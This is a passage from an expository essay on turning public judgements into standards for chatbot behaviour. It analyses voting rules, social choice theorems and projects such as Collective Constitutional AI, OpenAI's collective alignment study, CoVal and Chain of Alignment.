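Someone also has to decide what the groups are. If the developer merged B and C, the combined group's acceptance of R4 would be about 46%, so R4 would have no majority in any group and would drop out of the widest region. Splitting a group can shrink the region of bridging agreement. Suppose C consists of two equal halves, one in which 95% accept R1 and one in which 45% do. C as a whole accepts R1 at 70%, but if the halves counted as separate groups, the second would block R1.

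The two group rules are also sensitive to small samples. Suppose exactly 70% of each group accepts R1, and the developer asks 25 people from each. Each panel has about a 68% chance of reaching two-thirds, so all three have only about a 31% chance of doing so, and bridging agreement would usually reject a reply that should pass. The majority-of-any-group rule can instead pass a reply that should fail. If 40% of every group accepts a reply, panels of the same size have about a 39% chance of showing a majority in at least one group. Adding groups makes both errors more likely unless the panels grow too.

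For bridging agreement, there is at least some evidence that replies like R1 exist on divisive subjects. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* looks for responses with approval as high and as equal as possible among liberals and conservatives. Deliberately balanced responses had average approval scores above 0.60 on both sides. The usual responses of all the models tested except Grok scored higher with the more liberal side.

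### Between the average and the worst-off

A developer doesn't have to choose between a plain average and a veto. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, used a formula from welfare economics that runs smoothly from one to the other. If person i would agree with a statement to degree u(i), the group's score is:

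W = [ (u(1)^(1−α) + … + u(n)^(1−α)) / n ]^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how much weight low scores get. When α is 0, W is the ordinary mean. As α grows, one unhappy person pulls the score down further, and in the limit W equals the lowest score in the group. (When α is exactly 1, the formula becomes the geometric mean.)

If we replace individual scores with the three groups' acceptance rates, weighted by the groups' original sizes, R1 stays at 70 for every α. R2 starts at 72 and falls as α increases, to about 69 when α is 0.5, to 65 when α is 1, and to 30 in the limit. So even mild concern for low scores puts R1 ahead.

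The formula isn't useful for individual yes/no marks. If every score is 0 or 1, any α below 1 ranks the responses in the same order as the plain acceptability share. When α is 1 or more, a response scores above zero only if everyone accepts it. A developer who wants a rule between these two has to sort people into groups or ask for degrees of approval.

Bakker and colleagues put 3,211 people in Britain into small groups and asked them to write their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters drafted 16 statements that the group might agree on. Another model predicted how far each member would agree with each draft, and a formula used these predictions to pick the best one. Members then rated how far they agreed with the chosen statements on a seven-point scale. In groups that had started out divided, a statement from the main version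 of the system won at least some agreement from every member 41% of the time.

The main version used the ordinary mean. Bakker and colleagues also tried the lowest score and the geometric mean, and found no reliable difference in average agreement or in how much the most reluctant member agreed. They suggest that the statements chosen by the mean already reflected minority views. The drafts were written to find common ground, so the best of the 16 may often have been a reply like R1, which does well under every rule. The choice of rule should matter more when no such reply exists, or when the boundary must cover replies that nobody wrote as a compromise.

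Leaving out people's opinions had a clearer effect. In some rounds the researchers withheld the opinions of one or two of the five members from the drafting model without telling the members. Those whose opinions were withheld agreed with the result about half a point less than the others did, although they rated its quality about the same. A well-written statement can therefore be less acceptable to people who weren't consulted, which is a reason to measure acceptance among everyone it is meant to represent.

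### Why averaging can shrink a minority's influence

People's judgements of particular responses don't show how they would judge new ones. One remedy is to learn a small model of each person's preferences and average the models. Computer scientists proposed this for the Moral Machine, an online study in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should sacrifice in an unavoidable crash. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analysed how such averaging affects a minority.

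The proposal describes each outcome with a list of numbers, such as how many pedestrians and how many passengers die. Each person has a matching list of weights. A person's score for an outcome is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. The car averages everyone's weights and chooses the outcome that scores highest with those averages.

It helps to picture each list of weights as an arrow. Two people whose arrows point the same way agree about everything, and two whose arrows point in opposite directions disagree about everything. If outcomes are spread evenly in all directions, people whose arrows are 90° apart disagree about half of all pairs of outcomes. Feffer and colleagues imagine a majority whose members all share one arrow and a minority whose members all share another. The average arrow lies somewhere between the two, and the minority wins a dispute only when the average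 sides with it:

minority's share of disputes = (angle from majority to average) / (angle from majority to minority)

A minority of 30% wins less than 30% of disputes, and its share falls as the two groups disagree more. If its arrow is 60° from the majority's, it wins about 28%. At 90° it wins 26%, at 150° about 13%, and if the two groups are exactly opposed, it wins nothing. This happens because opposing weights cancel out and leave only the majority's surplus, and the more the groups disagree, the more their weights cancel.

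So far everyone has answered honestly, but if people can exaggerate, the minority does even worse. Suppose the 30% group's true arrow is 90° from the majority's, and the group reports it honestly. The majority can report an arrow about 25° from its own true one, on the side away from the minority. This exactly cancels the minority's pull, so the average points in the direction the majority wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always do this, whatever the minority reports.

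The majority therefore wins every dispute in any pure equilibrium, where each group makes one definite report and neither could do better by changing it. If the average differed from the majority's true wishes, the majority would have a reason to change its report. No pure equilibrium exists when the groups are nearly equal in size and almost completely opposed, because each side keeps having a reason to revise its report. For a 30% minority, this happens at an angle of about 155° or more.

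These results depend on strong assumptions. One is that everyone within a group wants exactly the same thing. Feffer and colleagues assume this to keep the analysis simple, and they expect the problem to survive in more varied groups. The strategic result also requires that people can report any arrow they like, and that they know the groups' sizes and which way the average points. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members don't need to conspire, because each does best by exaggerating in the same direction. An annotator paid to rate a hundred responses lacks the necessary knowledge and has little reason to exaggerate, but an organised campaign responding to an open public vote might have both the knowledge and the motive.

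A person who gives yes/no marks can't exaggerate in this way, since the most they can do for a response is accept it. But under a simple majority rule, a minority can still lose every dispute, even when everyone answers honestly. Suppose a 70% majority all accept a response and a 30% minority all reject it. The rule admits the response, and would block it if the groups swapped opinions. With a threshold above 70%, the minority can block what the majority likes but still can't get anything admitted that the majority rejects.

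Feffer and colleagues find something similar when they replace the average of each weight with its median. No individual gains by lying, but the majority always gets its way. They also consider picking one person at random and applying that person's preferences to everyone. This gives the 30% minority its way 30% of the time, and nobody has a reason to lie. Economists have disliked this method because it leaves so much to chance, and the public would probably find it odd for one randomly chosen person to decide what a chatbot may say.

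### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The study of rules like these is called social choice theory, and it is best known for proofs that certain attractive combinations of properties are impossible. Its modern form dates from Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951. Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a single social ranking. He wanted the rule to work for any set of individual rankings and to meet three conditions:

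- If everyone prefers X to Y, society ranks X above Y.
- Society's ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- The social ranking is consistent, so that if X is above Y and Y is above Z, X is above Z.

The only rule that meets all of these conditions is a dictatorship, in which society's ranking always follows one person's. Majority voting fails on consistency. If one person ranks three replies X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The Borda count avoids such loops but breaks the second condition, as it did when including Z made Y win.

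*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to RLHF and concludes that a democratic process with these properties would have to give all authority to a single rater. That is true for rankings, but a developer can avoid this result by giving up one of the conditions. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points out that economists have spent decades studying weaker versions of Arrow's conditions, and that this work has produced many usable voting methods.

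The same paper notes that a similar theorem applies to rules that turn rankings into a winner or a set of acceptable options, so producing a region instead of a ranking doesn't avoid the problem by itself. A system can avoid it by asking people for something other than rankings. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) describes numerical ratings as one established way to avoid Arrow's theorem, and yes/no marks are the simplest numerical ratings. Acceptability shares are numbers, so ranking responses by them can't produce a loop, and the comparison between R1 and R2 depends only on the marks for R1 and R2. If everyone accepts R1 and rejects R2, then R1 ranks higher, and no single rater decides the outcome.

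In return, the developer has to assume that a yes means the same thing from everyone. In Chua and colleagues' study, the strictest participant accepted an average of 1.33 of the three responses to a prompt, and the most generous accepted 2.69. They judged different prompts, so the material may explain some of the difference. But if the generous participant had a lower standard, that person's favourites would gain an advantage over the strict participant's. The developer also has to assume that people would mark a response the same way whatever they saw beside it. Participants in the Malaysian study rarely rejected every response to a prompt, which makes this assumption a little doubtful.

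Amartya Sen proved another theorem, about personal rights. Suppose a prudish man and his neighbour each have the right to decide whether a chatbot gives them frank advice about sex, and only one of them can have it. He would most like nobody to have it, but would rather have it himself than let her have it. She would most like him to have it, because it might do him good, and would least like nobody to have it. His right means that nobody having the advice beats him having it. Her right means that her having it beats nobody having it. Both prefer him having it to her having it. These three judgements form a loop, so the rule has to violate one person's right or override the preference they share.

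*AI Alignment and Social Choice* concludes that a rule that always respects unanimous preferences can protect the rights of at most one individual. The loop arises only because both neighbours have preferences about what the other reads. A developer could reasonably ignore those preferences and let each user decide private matters, but people who vote on what other people's chatbots may say have been asked for exactly that kind of preference.

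*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) warns that established results in social choice theory need adjusting before they apply to RLHF, because RLHF differs from an election. For example, an election has a short list of candidates, while a chatbot can produce an almost endless variety of responses. A theorem about the marks people gave also does not establish how well an AI judge extends those marks to new text.

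*Voting by Committees* (Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou, 1991) also gives a positive result that fits consensus regions well. It studies voters who choose any number of objects from a list, as club members might choose which applicants to admit. For each object, the rule specifies which sets of voters are enough to select it, and adding supporters to such a set never makes it insufficient. Simple majorities, supermajorities, bridging agreement and the majority of any group all have this form. The paper proves that nobody can gain by misreporting under such a rule if voters' preferences are separable, which here means that whether a person wants R2 in the region doesn't depend on which other replies are in it. It also proves that no other rules have this property if every possible set of objects has to be achievable.

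The highest-share rule is not among them, because it admits only one reply. In the version of the example where B is the largest group, R3 beats R1 by 70.5% to 70%. If one person in a hundred accepts both replies, prefers R1 and falsely marks R3 as unacceptable, R1 wins.

*A maximal domain for strategy-proof and no-vetoer rules* (2014) shows that if any preferences beyond the separable ones are allowed, no rule can both remove the incentive to lie and deny every individual a veto. Real preferences about chatbots may well not be separable. Someone might accept a reply recommending the care home only if the chatbot may also recommend that the daughter take her father in, because allowing just one of these replies would be biased.

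The threshold rules lose their protection against dishonest marks if a chatbot chooses its reply from those in the region. A club can admit every applicant it likes, but a chatbot usually gives one reply to each question, so each reply admitted to the region reduces the chance of the others appearing. A supporter of R2 then has a reason to reject R1, even if they find it perfectly acceptable.

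## Writing the consensus down for an AI judge

Counting rules work only for replies that people have already marked, so an AI judge has to extend the boundary to all the others. A developer could train the judge directly on the marks, but then nobody could read the boundary or correct one part of it. The best-known projects therefore turn people's answers into text, such as a list of principles or a checklist, and give it to the judge.

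OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives further reasons for writing things down. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Such a document lets outsiders tell whether an odd behaviour is a bug or a deliberate choice, and it gives staff in different departments a shared vocabulary and the company a list of the kinds of behaviour to test.

Text also has drawbacks. Someone has to turn opinions into statements, choose among them, combine similar ones and rephrase the result for the judge, which then has to interpret it. The meaning can change at every step. Konya and colleagues relied on experts to turn public objectives into written rules, but three other projects tried to stay closer to people's own words or judgements.

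### A constitution by vote

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) how they turned the answers into a constitution and trained a model on it.

The 1,002 participants were representative of US adults by age, gender, income and region, although the recruitment company's tools couldn't track race. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because trials without this filter had attracted a lot of spam. They assumed the filter would cause little bias because 58% of Americans had already heard of ChatGPT, but the filter required much more than having heard of it.

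Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add statements of their own for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 seed statements to show what a useful one looked like. Participants then contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, which is about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34 votes per person, but that is the number of votes divided by the number of statements.)

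The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything off the subject, which left 275 statements. They also removed requests that a constitution couldn't deliver, such as one participant's request that the AI report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing. These removals cut about three-quarters of what people wrote before anyone looked at the vote totals. The average participant had voted on roughly one in seven of the remaining statements.

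To choose among the 275, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into opinion groups according to how they had voted, and found two. The measure multiplies the estimated chances that a member of each group would agree with a statement s:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

This is a form of bridging agreement, though it works slightly differently from a rule based on the least supportive group. The cut-off was 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85% support in each group, or with unanimous support in one group and 73% in the other. A statement with 84% in both would fail, even though neither group had serious doubts about it. The number of groups also matters, since 85% support in each of three groups would give a score of only 0.61.

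The figure of 0.723 came from matching the number of ideas in another document, not from a judgment about how much agreement is enough. Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution Anthropic had already written for its model Claude, then took public statements from the top of the ranking down until they also had 95 ideas. They wanted the two documents to be similar in length so that the same training method would be likely to work with both. If Anthropic's document had been half as long, the American public's would have had about half as many principles. The researchers could instead have kept every statement and used the more popular ones more often in training, an option they mention but didn't try.

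Statements that divided the two groups were excluded at this stage. One said the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another said it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. The finished document still has one principle that favours responses encouraging the common good and another that favours responses respecting human autonomy. Participants agreed that both are good but disagreed about which should take priority, and the document doesn't address that disagreement. This trade-off is central to the case of the woman with the ageing father, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

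The researchers next merged statements that made the same point. The judge applies one principle at a time, so an idea that appears in ten principles has more influence than one that appears in a single principle. Merging removed only some of the repetition. At least ten of the 75 final principles require truth or accuracy in some form, while one concerns people with disabilities.

Finally, they rewrote each statement as an instruction to the judge. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This replaces a minimum standard with a comparison. Someone who agrees that a chatbot should be respectful may be content with ordinary politeness, but the judge must always prefer the more respectful of two polite responses, and the instruction doesn't define when a response is respectful enough.

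Some of the results were strange. One principle reads "Choose the response that is least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's principles declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's principles wrote one. Participants probably didn't want the model to refuse adults who ask for a scary story. Another principle favours responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement", presumably because participants wanted an AI that improves. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model answered "Absolutely!" and claimed to become smarter with more data, although it couldn't learn from its conversations.

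### How different was the public's version?

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints the 75 public principles alongside the 58 that Anthropic wrote, and estimates that about half of the concepts overlap. The public list has more on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. It also tends to describe good behaviour to encourage, while Anthropic's list more often describes bad behaviour to avoid.

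The overlap between the two constitutions is weaker evidence of independent agreement than it seems. The researchers had based seven of their 21 seed statements on Anthropic's constitution, and at least five of those seven reappear in the public one. One example Anthropic gives of the similarity, a principle about the human rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment, is almost word for word one of the seeds. Participants voted for that principle, but they didn't come up with it themselves. Huang and colleagues think the seeds are unlikely to have made a material difference, because they were a small part of the 275 statements.

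Anthropic trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. Both models had the same design as Claude Instant 1.2, a 2023 model, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. They did almost equally well on general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the other) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Another test used questions that didn't contain enough information to answer, to see whether the models would fall back on stereotypes. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement for disability, which only the public's constitution singled out.

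Both models answered opinion-poll questions more like liberal Americans than conservative ones, and the public's principles didn't change this. The principles did make the answers 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of every political group. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public's model more often declined to give an opinion. The public had asked for an impartial chatbot, which wouldn't answer polls the way the public does.

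Raters who chatted with both models found them about equally helpful. On harm, the models' Elo scores differed by 22 points, which means one model would win about 53% of comparisons. The paper labels this score "harmlessness" in its text and "harmfulness" in its results table, so it isn't clear which model raters judged less harmful.

The two models differed only in their constitutions, so the text probably did cause the drop in bias, although each model was trained only once and chance could have played a part. It is much harder to say whether the public's model moved closer to what 1,002 Americans wanted, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well a model followed its principles and didn't ask participants to judge the result.

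### OpenAI's Model Spec and the 80% figure

People who vote for "respectful" don't see how a judge will apply the word. OpenAI instead showed people responses and used their reactions to revise the text. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a full trial with about as many. The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third in the United States, and all could read English.

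Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different things from a chatbot. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their ranking and scored possible criteria for a good response. OpenAI generated three of the responses to represent different opinions about the ideal answer, and the fourth came from its model GPT-4o.

Participants didn't read the Model Spec, so to compare it with their views, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, an AI judge that receives the Spec and ranks the same four responses. When the ranker used GPT-5 Thinking, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism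 of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, not with the Spec itself. OpenAI points out that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the document. It might rank responses much as people do even without the Spec, so a fair test would compare its rankings with and without the Spec. The 80% is also an average that depends on the mix of prompts, and more questions about sex and politics would presumably have lowered it.

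OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new wording for the Spec. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the feedback and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed points that the automated method had missed, for example that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

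The automated method selects wording for its effect on one ranker. A sentence that corrects a quirk in how GPT-5 Thinking interprets the Spec could mislead another model or a person. OpenAI accepts that the results may change with the underlying model. The company also didn't ask participants about the final proposals, so they couldn't say whether the new wording was what they meant.

One change OpenAI adopted concerned political writing. The Spec already allowed general persuasive content, as long as it didn't manipulate people by exploiting the particular characteristics of an individual or group. The new wording made clear that this permission covers content for a broad audience on any political subject, including a particular politician or party.

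OpenAI set aside two other requests with considerable support, according to *OpenAI collective alignment Model Spec update*, an article about the study. Participants wanted the chatbot to write more political content tailored to particular people or groups, but OpenAI kept its restrictions because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants also wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI deferred until it did more research and product development.

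There is a reasonable argument for caution in both cases. A participant who ranks four responses sees one piece of tailored political writing, which may well look harmless, but the danger comes from producing ten million of them. OpenAI makes a similar point about erotica, which participants judged without having to consider children's safety or emotional dependence on a chatbot. But almost any public judgement leaves something out, so a company could use the same argument to set aside most of them, and the argument doesn't settle whether a company should have that power.

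Later changes to the Spec don't show what happened to the two requests. In its 2026 account, OpenAI mentions rules it has added since 2024 for autonomous agents and for users under 18, and says public feedback led to many changes, but it doesn't mention tailored political content or erotica.

### A checklist for every prompt

A document that covers every conversation has to be fairly general. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) instead uses data from the same OpenAI study to build a separate checklist for each prompt.

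Participants saw six ready-made criteria with each prompt and rated them from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant that a response should do what the criterion described, a negative rating meant that it shouldn't, and the size of the number showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. Language models then removed entries that were unclear, contradictory or irrelevant. That left 986 prompts with around 15,000 criteria, about 15 per prompt. If everyone saw the same six for a given prompt, participants wrote roughly 9,000 of the criteria.

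A response earns points for each criterion it meets, and its score is the total divided by the highest total achievable. Each criterion is worth:

points = mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that many people rated, but not much more, since 16 raters count only twice as much as one. This matters because participants didn't see one another's criteria, so each criterion a participant wrote has only that person's rating. A ready-made criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average gets 10 points, the same as a criterion that one person writes and rates 10. The mean also hides disagreement. A criterion that half the raters rate 8 and the other half rate −8 gets zero points, just like one that nobody cares about.

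Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version, CoVal-core. A language model, with human review, rewrote each criterion as something a response should do, merged those that overlapped, and kept up to four of the highest-rated criteria that were compatible with one another. About 95% of prompts ended up with four. A response's score on CoVal-core is the fraction of these criteria it meets.

One prompt asks whether universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need, would help the US economy. Pruning reduced its 13 criteria to four:

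| Full checklist | Short checklist |
|---|---|
| Four criteria asking for data, pilot studies, or examples from history and other countries | Cite evidence from pilots and studies, including international results |
| Two asking for the arguments or effects on both sides | Present pros and cons so that users can form their own conclusion |
| One penalising any hint that poorer people are lazy | Do not imply that poorer people are lazy |
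| One asking for serious discussion of the risk that people will work less, and one suggesting a payment low enough to keep them working | Discuss effects on work, including how a low payment could preserve incentives |
| One penalising a one-sided stance | No separate criterion |
| One asking for neutrality unless the evidence is overwhelming | None |
| One asking the model to avoid moral or policy outcomes unrelated to the economy | None |
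| One asking how and why the idea arose | None |

Much of this tidying is sensible, such as merging four requests for evidence into one instruction, and few people will miss the history. Losing the exception to neutrality is more serious. One criterion would have let the model take a side if the evidence was overwhelming, and under another the response would give details of both sides so that it could "come to its conclusion". In the short checklist, only the user reaches a conclusion. A response that weighed the evidence and decided that basic income would damage the economy might satisfy the people behind those two criteria, but it could lose a quarter of its marks.

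Pruning can also promote a view. The suggestion of a payment that keeps people from starving but doesn't cover all their bills reads like one participant's own addition. If so, nobody else rated it, but a response must now discuss it to get full marks.

Another prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full checklist has one criterion for including relevant Islamic context and another for avoiding religious commentary unless the user wants it. The short checklist drops both but keeps a criterion for using simple analogies or metaphors. Requiring criteria to be compatible gives bland ones an advantage. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants.

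### Testing the checklists

To test whether the checklists predicted people's preferences, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 newcomers from 31 countries. They used 140 of the prompts and asked participants to rank three responses to each. One was the response the original participants had liked best. The other two were rewrites of it, one guided by the full checklist and one aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity.

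When two responses had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores predicted the average ranking of everyone who saw a prompt better. The full checklists ordered 75% of pairs as the group did, and the short ones 76%. A group is easier to predict than any one member because averaging evens out individual differences, but the checklist will usually be wrong about a participant who disagreed with the group.

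The two versions agreed on the order of about 90% of pairs, which suggests that pruning did very little harm on these prompts. But this was an easy test, because all three responses were versions of one popular answer, and none was likely to appeal mainly to the people whose criteria pruning had removed. On the four responses from the original study, which differed much more, scores from the full checklists matched the group's ordering only 61% of the time, and scores from the short ones matched it 58% of the time.

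### What the judge fills in

The AI judge decides what a principle means in a particular case, however carefully people word it. Some principles in the public's constitution for Claude leave almost all of that interpretation to the judge, such as those that call for the response that "has the most good qualities", or is "most worthwhile" or "most acceptable". The judge then has to decide which response is most acceptable, which people's votes were supposed to settle.

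More ordinary words also leave gaps. Suppose the judge has to pick the more respectful of two replies to the woman with the ageing father. One says a daughter should take him in, which could show more respect for him, while the other leaves the decision to her, which could show more respect for her. Voters in Kuala Lumpur and Chicago might all want a respectful chatbot and still choose different replies. A judge given only the word "respectful" would probably make the same choice for both cities.

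Vague wording also makes agreement look stronger than it is. Huang and colleagues measured how evenly votes split on each statement, from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split. The median was 0.25, which means about 87% of voters were on the same side if nobody passed. They suggest that public participation could therefore "transcend partisan divides", though they also note that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. Nearly everyone can agree that a chatbot should be honest and respectful, but a project that reaches consensus by using broader words leaves the judge to decide more of what those words cover.

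*Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) offers a theory of where the judge's answers come from. It tries to explain why a model can become safer through RLAIF, which trains it on its own judgements, even though it receives no new information about what is safe. Young's "latent value hypothesis" is that the model has already absorbed human values during pretraining, when it first learned from text, but makes little use of them when it writes, because predicting the next word usually has nothing to do with values. A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" would then bring them out.

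The mathematics uses arrows, like the analysis of the Moral Machine. Inside the model, every response corresponds to a long list of numbers. One arrow, w, points towards the responses that the model tends to write. Another, v, points towards those that the judge prefers when it applies a particular principle. Training on the judge's choices changes the model's tendency from w to:

w + λv

The number λ is larger when the developer lets the model drift further from its starting point. In the simplest case, a small amount of this training makes the model safer if v is less than 90° from the direction of true safety. Young illustrates this with a toy example in which a model's alignment with safety can range from −1 to 1. It starts at 0.10 and either rises to 0.63 after training with a good principle or falls to −0.40 after training with a harmful one.

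The direction of v depends on the wording of the principle and on what the model learned in pretraining. Votes affect it only through the wording. If a model has learned what "acceptable" means mainly from English-language websites, training will move it towards those sites' standard, no matter who voted for the word or how many did. Young expects AI feedback to fail where norms are specific to a culture and poorly represented in the training text, or where they have changed since the model was trained. Young thinks developers still need human feedback in those cases.

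Harmless-looking wording can also have unexpected effects. Young suggests that a principle about authenticity or "not being preachy" might make a model less safe. The public's constitution has a similar principle, which favours responses that go along with the user's questions "without filter".

Young's paper reports no new experiments. It relies partly on earlier research that found a direction associated with refusing requests inside models that had not yet had any safety training. It also cites an experiment in which the trained model's quality fell by 4% when a smaller judge replaced a large one, and by another 11% with an even smaller judge. Larger models may be better judges because they have learned values more accurately, as the theory predicts, or because they are better at following instructions. The theory also assumes a single true standard of safety, which fits questions about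 bomb-making better than questions about care homes, and Young admits that communities have different norms. A more modest version of the claim is still hard to avoid, because when a principle doesn't settle a case, the judge has to answer using only its training.

OpenAI's two projects give a rough idea of how much this could matter. On the responses in the original study, scores based on the participants' own criteria matched the group's ordering about 60% of the time. On much the same material, GPT-5 Thinking agreed with participants about 80% of the time, even though it was using the Spec, which they hadn't written. The projects may have counted agreement differently, a checklist is a crude way to score a response, and the Spec may describe people's preferences unusually well. But the gap is also what we would expect if much of the ranker's success came from what the model had already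 learned about people's preferences.

Even a specific criterion leaves room for interpretation. In one CoVal prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The short checklist calls for a neutral tone that avoids personal opinions, but also for an affirmation that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, and it is hard to do both. Hitzig and colleagues show a response from GPT-5's chat version that received credit for both, even though it never made the affirmation and left a blank for the parent to fill in the family's belief. The second criterion had been read generously, as something closer to a demand for kindness than for moral endorsement.

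Examples can reduce this freedom. OpenAI argues that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people couldn't debate which content a model should refuse, and the model would make all those decisions. The Model Spec therefore includes pairs of acceptable and unacceptable responses to difficult prompts. In one pair, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The acceptable response provides the plan, while the unacceptable one begins with ethical questions. This pair leaves a judge less room to decide what "non-judgmental" means. But OpenAI's staff choose the examples and approve the final text.

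The public could supply the examples instead. A developer could ask a fresh sample of people to mark responses that the judge had marked, then add to the text the cases where the people and the judge disagreed. Huang and colleagues similarly suggest that future projects have participants judge a model's behaviour in particular cases. CoVal's follow-up study came closest to checking a written standard with the people behind it, since it brought back 685 of the original participants. But it asked them only which responses they preferred, which doesn't show whether they found all three acceptable, or none.

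## Applying the boundary as a filter or as a reward

Once an AI judge can score responses against a public standard, the developer has to decide how to use the scores. Using them as a filter can produce a very different chatbot from using them as a reward, even when the public judgements are the same. *Chain of Alignment*, by Konya and colleagues, suggests both uses and gives a detailed example of how to build such a score.

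### From public objectives to a score

Konya and colleagues think it is a mistake to build the score from the public's ratings of responses. In their example, Alice rates a chatbot's replies to someone in a health crisis. She wants the person to survive, so she prefers the reply she expects to help most, but she has no medical training and may be wrong. Her rating combines a goal nearly everyone shares with a prediction she is not qualified to make. The researchers therefore asked the public only about goals and values, and asked mental health experts which behaviour would serve those.

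Konya and colleagues covered three kinds of conversation: requests for information, problems that aren't urgent, and crises. In an online discussion, about 300 people submitted more than 1,000 statements about what a chatbot should achieve, avoid and respect. Only about ten people voted on each statement, so software predicted the missing votes. GPT-4 condensed the statements with broad support into objectives, experts reworded them, and about 300 people voted on the result. An objective passed if more than 75% of all voters and more than 66% of each demographic group supported it. Konya and colleagues call these thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

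The final list for each kind of conversation had 15 to 21 objectives, such as "The user avoids impulsive actions". Between 96% and 98% of voters supported each list as a whole, and support was at least 92% in every demographic group.

Seven experts then produced between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of conversation, with some help from GPT-4. They judged whether following each rule would help, hurt or make no difference to each objective. A rule's weight is the share of experts who expected it to help minus the share who expected it to hurt, averaged over the objectives. To score a response y to a prompt x, GPT-4o gives it a grade g on each rule that applies, from −1 if the response breaks the rule to 1 if it follows it. With w for the weights, the score is:

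score(x,y) = [w(1)g(1) + … + w(k)g(k)] / [w(1) + … + w(k)]

The scores correlated closely with the experts' own ratings of the 65 test responses (0.841). When one response served the objectives in the experts' view and another didn't, the scores ranked the first higher about 96% of the time (a measure called AUC, here 0.964). The weights contributed little to the correlation, which fell only to 0.833 when every rule had the same weight.

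An average lets a response make up for breaking one rule by following others. Suppose three rules apply, with weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. A response that follows the two heavier rules perfectly and breaks the lightest still gets a good score, 0.67, even if the broken rule mattered most in that conversation. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their formula treats each rule's effect as independent of the others.

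### Agreement on goals and agreement on responses

The near-unanimous support applies only to lists of goals. In an earlier project by some of the same researchers, 76% of the people asked supported a policy for how a chatbot should handle mental health. Konya and colleagues suspect that support was higher for the goals because people didn't have to agree about what would work. The goals may also have been easier to support because they were vaguer, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

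The link between goals and rules is much weaker. The rules' average weight was 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1, and individual rules ranged from 0.13 to 0.65. Konya and colleagues regard this as reasonable alignment. A low weight doesn't necessarily mean that a rule is bad. A rule gets a weight of about 0.33 if every expert agrees that it serves a third of the objectives and has no bearing on the others, but also if only a third of the experts consider it useful. The average could therefore reflect specialised rules, disputed rules or both.

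Only experts rated the responses, so the correlation of 0.841 between the scores and their ratings doesn't show how closely the scores match the public's ratings. If the experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.6 with the public's, the correlation between the scores and the public's ratings could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.94. The voters were also unusually positive about AI. Only 19% were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 52% in a national survey.

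Almost everyone might agree that the woman with the ageing father shouldn't act on impulse. Under one of the experts' rules, the chatbot should avoid unsolicited advice on personal decisions. She asked for advice, but a strict grader might still mark down R2, which recommends the care home, and R3, which says a daughter should take her father in. Most people in the earlier example found both responses acceptable.

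### The same judgements as a filter and as a reward

Suppose an untrained chatbot gives the woman R1, the careful reply, 40% of the time. It gives R2 30% of the time, R3 20%, and R4, the reply that God forbids leaving a parent to strangers, 10%. As before, the replies have acceptability shares of 70%, 72%, 54% and 30.5%. We'll assume for now that the judge estimates these shares exactly.

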